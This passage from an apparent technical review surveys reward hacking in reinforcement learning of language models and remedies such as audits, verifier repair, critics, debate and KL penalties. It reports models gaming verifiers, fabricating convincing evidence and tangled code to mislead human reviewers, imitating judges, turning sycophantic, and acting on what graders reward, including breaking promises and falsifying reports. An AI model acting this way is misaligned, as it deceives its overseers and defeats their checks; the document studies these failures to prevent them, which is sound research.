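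The same swap rules out a guaranteed remedy based only on the record. Suppose a controller's next update raises A from 30% to 35% of responses and lowers B from 20% to 15%. If B is the hack, the update has reduced hacking and increased correct responses, but if A is the hack, it has done the opposite. Moya and colleagues call control selective if it lowers the probability of hacks without lowering that of correct responses. They prove that no controller limited to the record can guarantee selective control on every account that fits the record.

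They illustrated the result on a bandit problem, using the penalty on large policy gradients that Ackermann and colleagues proposed. Without the penalty, training was selective at every recorded moment under the first account and never under the second. With a strong penalty, it was never selective under the first account and was selective less than a quarter of the time under the second. Tuning the penalty changed which account it suited, but they could not tell from the record which account was true.

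### KL penalties and the limits of the proof

A KL penalty depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so it produces the same update whichever responses are hacks. A small divergence limits how far the rate of hacking can rise from its starting value, but it also limits how far the rate can fall.

The proof assumes that the verifier stays fixed and that nobody knows in advance which accepted responses are correct. It therefore has to allow for every possible labelling of those responses, including one in which the proper Fibonacci program is a hack and the shortcut is correct. Anyone who can read the two programs would immediately rule out that labelling. Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, but dropping this assumption only adds more labellings to distinguish.

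The theorem therefore shows that a successful monitor must use some information about the task that the verifier didn't provide. It doesn't show that monitors fail in practice, because they can have other sources of information. A language model that reads the responses can use what it has learned about correct work, and the isomorphic check for train puzzles used the fact that renaming a train shouldn't change the answer. This information need not come from people, but for medical advice or essays it may be hard to get from anywhere else.

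### Projected audit correction

An audit reveals whether one accepted response is correct, which rules out every account that disagrees. Moya and colleagues use these labels to correct each training step:

1. Audit some of the accepted responses, choosing each with a known probability ρ.
2. Estimate *h*, the gradient of the probability of hacking. Each audited hack contributes the gradient of its own log-probability, divided by ρ so that it also represents hacks that nobody audited. Every other response contributes zero, and the average runs over all the responses generated.
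3. Remove the part of *h* that lies along *g*, the gradient of acceptance. Call the remainder *h*⊥.
4. Move the parameters along *g* − λ*h*⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

The remainder in step 3 is

*h*⊥ = *h* − (*g* · *h*/‖*g*‖²) *g*

This step is needed because hacks and correct responses share parameters. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient of correctness is (2, −1) while the gradient of hacking, *h*, is (2, 1). Raising the first parameter increases both, perhaps because it makes the model write code that runs at all. The gradient of acceptance is their sum, (4, 0). Subtracting *h* lowers hacking at a rate of 5, but it also lowers correctness at a rate of 3. Removing the part of *h* along (4, 0) leaves (0, 1), and subtracting that lowers hacking and raises correctness, each at a rate of 1.

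The two rates match because acceptance is the sum of correctness and hacking. If a correction leaves the growth of acceptance alone, correct responses must gain whatever hacks lose. The correction still has to outweigh the ordinary training step, which in this example raises hacking at a rate of 8. Hacking therefore falls only if λ is above 8. In general, hacking falls and correctness rises at the current policy if

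λ‖*h*⊥‖² > *h* · *g*

The theorem behind this has two conditions. The probabilities of correct responses and hacks must be positive and change smoothly, and the audits must cover every hack that the policy could produce during the period in question. To bound the hacked share *q* over the whole period, the correction must also stay strong enough, meaning that ‖*h*⊥‖² is at least κ*pq* for some positive constant κ, where *p* is the probability of acceptance. Then

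*q*(*t*) ≤ e^(−λκ*t*) *q*(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκ*t*))

where D is the greatest pressure that the verifier's rewards exert towards hacks during the period. The influence of the initial hacked share fades, and what remains is at most D/4λκ. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 1, for example, the bound settles at 10%, and doubling the strength of the correction halves it.

No developer could audit every hack that a language model might produce. But partial audits can work if they push the policy in roughly the same direction as auditing every hack would. In a bandit with a small neural network as its policy, auditing a small, fixed set of responses left hacking common at the end of training, while larger sets brought it close to zero. Choosing responses at random in every round keeps any kind of hack from going permanently unaudited, but it makes the updates noisy. If the developer audits 1% of accepted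 responses, each hack found counts as 100, and a single update may point the wrong way.

### The test on a language model

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on their digit-replacement task, in which Qwen2-0.5B could pass by copying a hint whose last two digits were right. Each run generated 320 responses. The table gives results on test prompts, averaged over five runs except in the first row:

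| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

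Auditing a quarter of accepted responses worked nearly as well as auditing all of them and reduced the average number of audits per run from about 293 to 72.

Most of the benefit came from the labels, and the projection made less difference than the theory might suggest. Correctness rose sooner with the projection, reaching 85.0% after five rounds compared with 65.6% without it (on a separate set of prompts). By the end, the version without the projection was slightly ahead, though by less than the variation between runs.

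These labels were exact because they came from a program that knew the replacement rules, and no person judged any response. The experiment shows how much a few correct labels can achieve, but it is not evidence that human reviewers could provide them. A developer who has exact labels for every accepted response can use them as the verifier, so the results with partial audits are more useful. Moya and colleagues didn't compare their correction with the most obvious use of an audit, removing the reward from any response that fails it.

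### What a caught hack should earn

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied that simpler approach in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* and found that removing the reward is often not enough under GRPO. Suppose a group contains one hack and three failures, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the hack has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. If an audit lowers the hack's reward to 0, all four responses tie and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the audit lowers it to −1, the advantages become −0.75 and +0.25, so the update discourages the hack as strongly as the original reward would have encouraged it.

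If a verifier gives *a* for a pass and *b* for a failure, a reward of 2*b* − *a* reverses the update in this way. The reversal is exact only when every accepted response in the group is a hack and every other response receives *b*.

An audit can also achieve more in a group with few accepted responses, because GRPO gives extra weight to a rare success. In a group of 16, GRPO reinforces a hack 15 times as strongly when it is the only accepted response as when it is one of 15. Hacks also tend to make up more of the accepted responses on hard prompts, where few responses pass. The proposed method audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted responses, until its budget runs out.

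The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, where the model could pass by writing its own test function. About a quarter of responses were hacks at the start. The budget was enough to audit a third of the accepted responses, and the reward was reversed for any hack caught. When the groups with the fewest passes were audited first, hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Late in training, hacking was still between 36% and 52% when groups were audited in random order, and between 46% and 56% when individual responses were chosen at random. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first also used about half as many labels, because fewer responses were accepted once hacking had declined.

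The choice of which groups to audit and the choice of reward for a caught hack depended on each other. When a caught hack received the same reward as an ordinary failure, auditing the groups with the fewest passes was no better than auditing random groups.

On the Countdown-Code puzzles, accuracy on new problems was within about two points of a full audit's, using 28% of the labels. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* also tested a random audit that divides each correction by the audit probability, much as Moya and colleagues do in step 2. This also reduced hacking, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower. The correction was right on average, so the researchers attribute the loss to noisier updates and to which responses were audited.

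The auditor in both experiments was a stricter automatic check, such as a problem's full test suite. The same arithmetic would apply to human auditors if they can judge responses to hard problems reliably.

### Patching the verifier

People can also use what they find to repair the verifier. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe the usual routine, in which a designer writes a reward, trains an agent on it, watches what the agent does, and edits the reward to remove the unwanted incentive. For a language model, this means reading responses with high rewards, since training moves the policy towards whatever the verifier overrates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the routine is slow and ad hoc, and that it needs reinforcement learning expertise that many specialists in other fields lack.

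A patch to the verifier can do more than a single audit label because it applies to every later response. A reviewer who notices the Fibonacci shortcut can mark that one program as wrong, or can add a test for fib(7), which the shortcut will fail every time. The policy might then learn to hard-code the answer for 7 as well, so reviewers have to keep reading its programs.

Counting the errors that a patch removes is a poor way to judge its value. Li and colleagues compared two patches for a verifier in their multiplication task with planted errors. The verifier accepted two wrong answers on each of the 64 prompts, one that was the same on every prompt and one that varied. The first patch removed the shared answer from every prompt, and the second removed the varying answers. Each patch therefore eliminated 64 errors, and a check of the verifier on a fixed list of answers would rate the two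 equally.

Training gave very different results. At the learning rate the researchers' selection rule picked, accuracy reached 98.7% after the first patch and 90.9% after the second, a gap of 8 points. At three times that learning rate, where training amplified the shared error, the gap was 38 points, with a standard error of 9. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer who had chosen the wrong patch would not have seen the mistake in the reward curve.

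The 38-point gap is better evidence than the 8-point gap that shared errors deserve priority. When each prompt had its own parameters, the first patch still led by 6 points, because the original model gave the two kinds of wrong answer at different rates. That difference in rates accounts for most of the 8-point gap but only a small part of the 38-point gap.

Li and colleagues conclude that an audit should check whether the wrong answers the verifier accepts are ones the model already gives across many prompts. A reviewer could sort accepted errors by kind and patch the kind that passes on the most prompts, even if fixing a longer list of isolated mistakes would look like more progress. Sorting errors is harder for a language model than for the multiplication task, where a shared error was always the same two-digit string, because a language model can make the same mistake in many different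 words.

### Correcting a reward from preferences

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate the repair. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the designer's proxy reward and learns a correction δ from comparisons. In their notation, an agent in situation *s* takes an action *a* and arrives in situation *s*′, and the repaired reward is

r_new(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = r_proxy(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + δ(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

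In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects complete runs from it and from a reference policy, which can be older or simpler. A person then compares pairs of runs, one from each policy, and says which is better. A neural network learns δ from all the comparisons so far before the next round.

The comparisons alone leave the repair underdetermined. If the reward prefers the wrong run, the network could raise the reward of the better run or lower that of the worse one. PBRR therefore minimises a sum of three terms:

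- the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which is small when the repaired reward agrees with the preferences
- a penalty on any correction to either run in pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly
- a penalty on corrections to the *better* run in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly

The last term makes the method lower the reward of bad behaviour instead of raising the reward of whatever the reference policy did. This suits proxies that overrate some behaviour, as most hackable ones do. Both penalties weigh less as comparisons accumulate, so the method can still raise a reward if the evidence requires it.

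The tests used four simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, controlling self-driving cars at a motorway junction, and watering tomatoes on a small grid. Each had a proxy reward known to cause hacking. In the traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles, so the cars learned to block the slip road and keep other vehicles off the motorway.

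Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the diabetes task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. There were fewer runs to look at than comparisons, because the method compares every run of one policy with every run of the other. The 361 comparisons, for example, involve only 19 runs from each policy.

After two rounds, PBRR performed much better than every rival method in three of the tasks and matched the best rival in the traffic task. The rivals included methods that learned a reward from preferences alone and methods that kept the proxy but penalised divergence from the reference policy, with the type and strength of the penalty chosen by looking at the true reward. In this last comparison, the reference policies were too weak to be worth staying close to, but they still helped show what was wrong with the proxy. PBRR worked about as well when the reference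 policy was a randomly initialised network.

The researchers simulated every preference in these experiments from the true reward, with some randomness added, because collecting so many from experts would have cost too much. In the tomato task, slightly more randomness made no difference, but doubling the noise setting reduced performance. At the doubled setting, a simulated reviewer who had been right about a pair 90% of the time would be right 75% of the time. None of the tasks involved a language model. PBRR also needs a proxy that contains some information about the goal, and it failed in the tomato task when the researchers started from a random reward.

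### Fresh comparisons on the current policy

PBRR collects new comparisons in every round because the policy keeps changing. A reward model learns from behaviour people have already compared, and training can then move the policy towards behaviour they haven't. But new comparisons help only if they add information the reward model lacks, as the tomato task illustrates. The agent should visit every tomato, but the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

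One rival method compared only runs of the current policy. Every run headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones happened to pass more of the three tomatoes on the way. The method learned to raise the reward for those three, so the next policy took the same path, and no comparison ever included a tomato on the other side of the grid.

Another competing method learned its reward from human preferences alone, without the proxy. People preferred runs with more visits to tomatoes, so after 1,800 comparisons the reward model rewarded the agent for being on any square with a tomato. The agent went to one tomato and stayed there. Human preferences had removed the designer's error, but the reward model had introduced a new one, which people could find only by looking at how the new policy behaved.

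Comparing the current policy with a reference policy avoids the first problem, but learning can stop too early. Once the current policy wins every comparison and the reward ranks the pairs the same way, PBRR makes no further changes, even if a much better policy exists. Replacing half of the comparisons with pairs from the current policy gave worse results in early rounds of the tomato and pandemic tasks, though it eventually did better than the standard method in the pandemic task.

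A repaired reward can also fail if training continues after the comparisons stop. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their final rewards for much longer than they had trained in each round of repair. Performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the diabetes task it eventually got worse. They advise training a new policy for only as long as the policies that people compared were trained. A developer who wants to train for longer should collect comparisons on the later policies too.

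## Where human review goes wrong and what it costs

Almost every label in the audit and repair experiments came from a program with access to the right answer. Human reviewers make mistakes, so a developer who relies on them adds a second imperfect verifier to the first. As before, how much these mistakes matter depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

Suppose people review every response the verifier accepts, and a hack earns a reward of 0 if they catch it and 1 if they don't. If they catch nine in ten clumsy hacks but only two in ten convincing ones, a clumsy hack earns 0.1 on average and a convincing one earns 0.8. Review lowers the average reward for hacking, but training now favours the hacks that people find hardest to recognise.

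### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real reviewers. The researchers used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model had to choose between two answers to questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and argue for its choice. They trained it once against a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and once against a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies.

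The programs were written for coding problems from a set called APPS, and there were too few human ratings of them to fit a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so training rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the problem's suite.

Reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes for each question. Ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The last column of the table covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

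| Task | Reward in training | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions | General reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of the models' answers that were correct barely increased. With the task-specific reward model, the reviewers ended up judging answers less accurately than chance.

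Reviewers tried at least as hard with the trained model. They spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so reviewers who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument.

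The programming result is less surprising, because the researchers designed that reward to resemble a hurried reviewer. The general reward model is better evidence, since developers commonly use preference data like Chatbot Arena's. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in three minutes, so reviewers with more time might have caught more errors. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models improved at the task and misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards probably caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

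### Agreement, time and money

A developer who has no correct answers to compare with may judge reviewers by how well they agree with each other, which can be misleading. In the programming study, reviewers' judgements correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with actual correctness. If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers' judgements would correlate at about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The reviewers must therefore have shared many mistakes, which a majority vote among more reviewers would not remove.

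Wen and colleagues paid reviewers $3 for each correct judgement of a question and $1.50 for each wrong one. For programs, they paid between $1 and $9, depending on whether the reviewer was right and how confident they were. The whole study took 150 hours of reviewing.

Careful review takes much longer. In the OpenAI study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors write reviews of code from ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and the code was usually quite short, but the median review still took about 50 minutes.

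The reward model for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, used 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert. Reviewing one response to each prompt for 50 minutes would take 27,500 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Developers usually collect comparisons because choosing the better of two responses is much quicker, but reviewers are also easiest to fool when they judge quickly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

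Reviewers can also notice a problem and fail to prevent it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

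Before the launch, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who trialled the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because of the positive signals from users.

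That user trial was a poor check on this update because OpenAI's trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win users' approval would be expected to do well in it. The expert testers were judging something else, so their doubts were more informative than the size of the group might suggest.

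By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised several changes to its review:

- It would treat behavioural problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good and the evidence is only qualitative.
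- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and it would announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

The power to block a launch is the most important of these, because the testers' doubts had been available all along. It can also delay a launch unnecessarily, since testers will sometimes have doubts about a model that is fine. OpenAI gives no figures on how often that happens, so it is hard to say how much weight a vague impression deserves. For a routine update, though, a few days' delay to investigate does little harm.

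### Retraining the reward on fresh labels

Developers can also use reviews to keep the reward model up to date. In iterated RLHF, people label responses from the current policy, and the developer retrains the reward model on those labels, then trains the policy against the new reward model. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this as effective but expensive and time-consuming.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small Pythia models, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. Each round collected preferences on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the reference policy collapsed to negative true scores. By the fourth round, true scores stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds,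 and some over-optimisation remained at the end.

Two choices made a large difference. Training each reward model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, because an over-optimised policy was hard to repair even with a better reward model. However, restarting throws away useful learning along with the hacks.

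Another weakness of fresh labels, illustrated by the tomato-watering agent, is that the policy's own responses determine what people review and therefore what the next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse how this feedback loop can fail in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, so the policy moves towards whatever the reward model currently overrates. Retraining the reward model on the resulting responses can then reinforce its errors instead of removing them. In the paper's small simulations, this failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

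Their remedy anticipates the next round of retraining. Let r(*y*) be the reward model's score for a response and U(*y*) its true value. One gradient step of size η on the squared error ½(r − U)² changes the score by about

−η · (r(*y*) − U(*y*)) · ‖∇r(*y*)‖²

where ∇r is the gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters. An overrated response will therefore lose score at the next update, and an underrated one will gain. Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) applies this correction in advance:

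adjusted score = r(*y*) − γ · (r(*y*) − U(*y*)) · ‖∇r(*y*)‖²

Suppose γ‖∇r‖² is 0.5. A response that scores 9 but deserves 5 has an adjusted score of 7, while one that scores 8 and deserves 8 stays at 8 and ranks higher.

Gauthier and colleagues tested two versions of FPO on Llama-3.2-1B, using another language model to supply the preferences. The first version calculates the correction from those preferences, and it beat standard iterated RLHF in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. It needs a label for every response it evaluates, which defeats the purpose if labels are scarce. The second version estimates the correction from how the score changed between the two latest reward models. It won 55% of comparisons, excluding ties, but nearly half of the prompts were ties, so this is modest evidence at a small scale.

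FPO also depends on correct labels. If reviewers would approve a convincing wrong answer that the reward model currently scores low, FPO's formula counts that answer as underrated and raises its score. Its foresight about the reward model would then help the policy find answers that fool the reviewers.

### Models that side with the grader

Labels are only useful if a model behaves similarly when nobody is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they think a grader wants. In one example, a late training checkpoint had to produce a random odd number but answered 4 when a stray block of text suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

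To measure this tendency, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In the first set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and the developer prefers the opposite. In the second set, their preferences are reversed. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second copy 30% of the time, the grader gap is 50 points. A gap near zero would mean that the model's choice of style didn't depend on who preferred which style.

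The researchers applied this test to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. The gap stayed small when the documents set the developer against the user or against a fictional EU regulation, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The late checkpoint's choice to keep or break the promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

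To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards. One of these, based on gpt-oss-120b, had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This makes the measure more credible, but the main finding comes from a single training run, and safety training might have changed the result.

If the finding holds more widely, a model can pass a review for honesty because it believes the reviewer rewards honesty, and more reviews of the same kind would not reveal this. The researchers recommend auditing checkpoints during training as well as the finished model.

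### Stretching expert feedback

An expert's review is more useful when it includes written comments as well as a score. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research, with a stronger Claude model acting as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 reviews, so the researchers trained a weaker model to imitate the expert and collected new reviews at intervals to keep that model accurate.

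When the weaker model learned from complete written reviews, Haiku achieved the full improvement with a tenth of the reviews. Qwen needed a third of the reviews to achieve all of it, and achieved about 80% with a twentieth. When the weaker model learned only from scores, the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. Adding rubrics or example reviews to the weaker model's prompt recovered at most about a third of the improvement.

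These are large reductions, but a tenth of 100,000 reviews is still 10,000, which would take more than four years of full-time work at 50 minutes each. The comments also came from a language model, and human experts might write shorter or less consistent ones. Success meant a higher score from the expert, so a score that was higher by mistake would still count as an improvement.

### Critics that help reviewers

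AI critics can help people find mistakes they would otherwise miss. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out problems in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, so they knew what a good critique should find, and then ranked several critiques of each answer. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time.

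Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique and could add or delete comments wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. They deleted some of CriticGPT's reports of nonexistent bugs, but their reviews still contained more false or trivial complaints than those of people working alone.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Second reviewers who saw its critiques substantially lowered the ratings of 24% of the answers it flagged. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates how much critiques help people, because the 24% figure covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. Flagging suspicious answers is still useful when reviewers have little time.

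McAleese and colleagues did not test whether these better reviews lead to a better policy. They note that a critic might introduce consistent mistakes, which could do more damage in training than scattered human mistakes. CriticGPT is old by current standards, and today's models would probably catch more bugs.

### Debate

A fixed critic gives the policy another target to exploit. Debate avoids this by training the critic alongside the model it criticises. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to argue that the solutions were wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

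Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or a critic. The reward from the judge kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

The peak rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate made up about 45% of the difference. The stability is more valuable, because a developer with no correct answers can't tell when to stop training. In early experiments, training with a critic that did not learn worked no better than training without a critic, which suggests that a ready-made critic would be a poor substitute for one that learns.

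The critic can also hack the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, which restored the balance between critic and solver but left little room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The judge stayed more accurate when the solver could reply, though the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

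Progress was slow even when the critic was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The same critic learned to recognise wrong solutions well when it had to classify them itself, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge. Debate also needed more training steps than the ordinary method, partly because the solver and critic shared each batch.

In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, accuracy rose but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. The earlier studies they survey, which used human judges, also had mixed results. The first experiments showed no significant gain in accuracy. In a later one, debate helped when skilled people argued each side but not when GPT-4 did. In mathematics, a judge can at least check a disputed step. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise in subjective tasks, where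 developers most need help with review.

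## How the three remedies change one another

Audits, critics and debate affect the policy only through the reward. Their effect therefore depends on how the developer shapes that reward and how strongly a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

At the optimum under a KL penalty, the policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(R/β), where R is the response's average reward. Suppose a judge scores hacks r_H and correct answers r_G, and a transform T flattens the scores. Audits catch a fraction *c* of the hacks and give each one a reward of *f* instead. If the reference produces hacks and correct answers with probabilities p_H and p_G, the odds of a hack against a correct answer at the optimum are

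(p_H/p_G) · exp{[(1 − *c*)T(r_H) + *c**f* − T(r_G)]/β}

All three remedies act on the exponent, which starts out positive if the judge prefers the hack. A stronger KL penalty moves it towards zero, and flattening the scores can too, but only audits can make it negative. Once they do, a strong KL penalty weakens their effect, because it still moves the exponent towards zero.

### A cap works like a penalty that grows with the score

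Multiplying every reward by *k* has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by *k*. A nonlinear transform does something similar, but by a different amount at each score. Near a score *r*, it multiplies small differences by its slope T′(*r*), so it acts there like the raw reward with a coefficient of β/T′(*r*). For PAR, the sigmoid transform described earlier, with β = 0.005, this gives:

| Score gap over the reference response | PAR slope | Equivalent β for the raw reward |
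|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 2.0 |

PAR therefore resembles a KL penalty that is weak among ordinary responses and very strong among responses with extreme scores, whereas a standard KL penalty uses the same β for both.

This helps explain why Fu and colleagues got similar results from capping the raw reward and from raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. But they changed the two settings separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether using both is better than using one.

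This also complicates the paper's main comparison, because at the same β the KL penalty is effectively much weaker for the raw reward than for PAR. The raw reward's win rate of 0.1% came from a run with β = 0.005, and the paper's own test suggests that a larger β would have helped. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each transform.

GRPO breaks the equivalence between scaling the reward and scaling β. It divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation σ but usually leaves the KL term as it is. For a single prompt, the update is approximately

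(1/σ) · [∇J − βσ∇KL]

so the effective coefficient is βσ. Multiplying all the rewards by *k* now changes nothing. With a 0/1 verifier, σ is 0.5 on a prompt where half the responses pass and 0.22 on one where 5% pass. The penalty is therefore less than half as strong, relative to the reward, on the harder prompt, which is also where hacks tend to make up more of the accepted responses. It is equally weak on a prompt where 95% pass, but there it matters less.

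### What a bounded reward adds to a KL penalty

Bounding the reward prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues found with heavy-tailed rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the optimum can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most

e^(1/β)

The normalising constant Z is also at most e^(1/β), so an optimum always exists.

A bounded reward also prevents large gains when the divergence is tiny. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates the KL divergence to differences in probability, raising the average of such a reward by Δ requires a divergence of at least 2Δ² nats. In the earlier example with a 0/1 verifier, the average reward rose from 0.35 to 0.80, which requires at least 0.40 nats. The actual divergence was 0.42.

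In the earlier heavy-tailed example, rare extreme responses raised the average reward by about 10. If the reward were limited to between 0 and 1, they would raise it by at most 0.01. A fixed ceiling on the reward is enough by itself to prevent this failure.

For ordinary hacks, the protection depends on β. The limit e^(1/β) is 7.4 at β = 0.5, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 500 million at β = 0.05. At β = 0.001, it has more than 400 digits. With a tiny coefficient, the optimal policy can still hack almost every time, even if the reward is bounded.

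A large β has the opposite problem when the reward levels off. Suppose a model can give either a good answer with a score gap of 2 or an excellent one with a gap of 6. Let *a* be the probability of the excellent answer, *v* its log odds and *v*₀ the log odds in the reference. The gradient of the penalised objective is

*a*(1 − *a*)[ΔR − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

where ΔR is the difference between the two rewards. Learning stops when *v* has risen by ΔR/β. With raw scores, ΔR is 4, so at β = 0.1 the log odds can rise by 40. With PAR, ΔR is only 0.117 and they can rise by 1.17. If the reference gives the excellent answer 5% of the time, the optimum with PAR gives it only 14% of the time.

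That is good if the answer with the gap of 6 is a hack, but wasteful if the answer is excellent. A developer who flattens the reward may therefore want a smaller β, at least if the judge is reliable at the scores where the curve is still steep.

Fu and colleagues found that PAR's win rate was high around the point where the training reward levelled off. They suggest stopping training there, which avoids repeated evaluations on outside benchmarks. The raw reward offered no such stopping point because it kept rising.

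### The earlier example with a cap and audits

In the earlier example, 30% of the reference policy's responses are correct and 5% are accepted errors. The judge scores correct responses 0.8, accepted errors 1.0 and everything else 0. If the developer caps the score at 0.8, correct responses and accepted errors tie, and the hacked share returns to the reference policy's 14.3% at every β.

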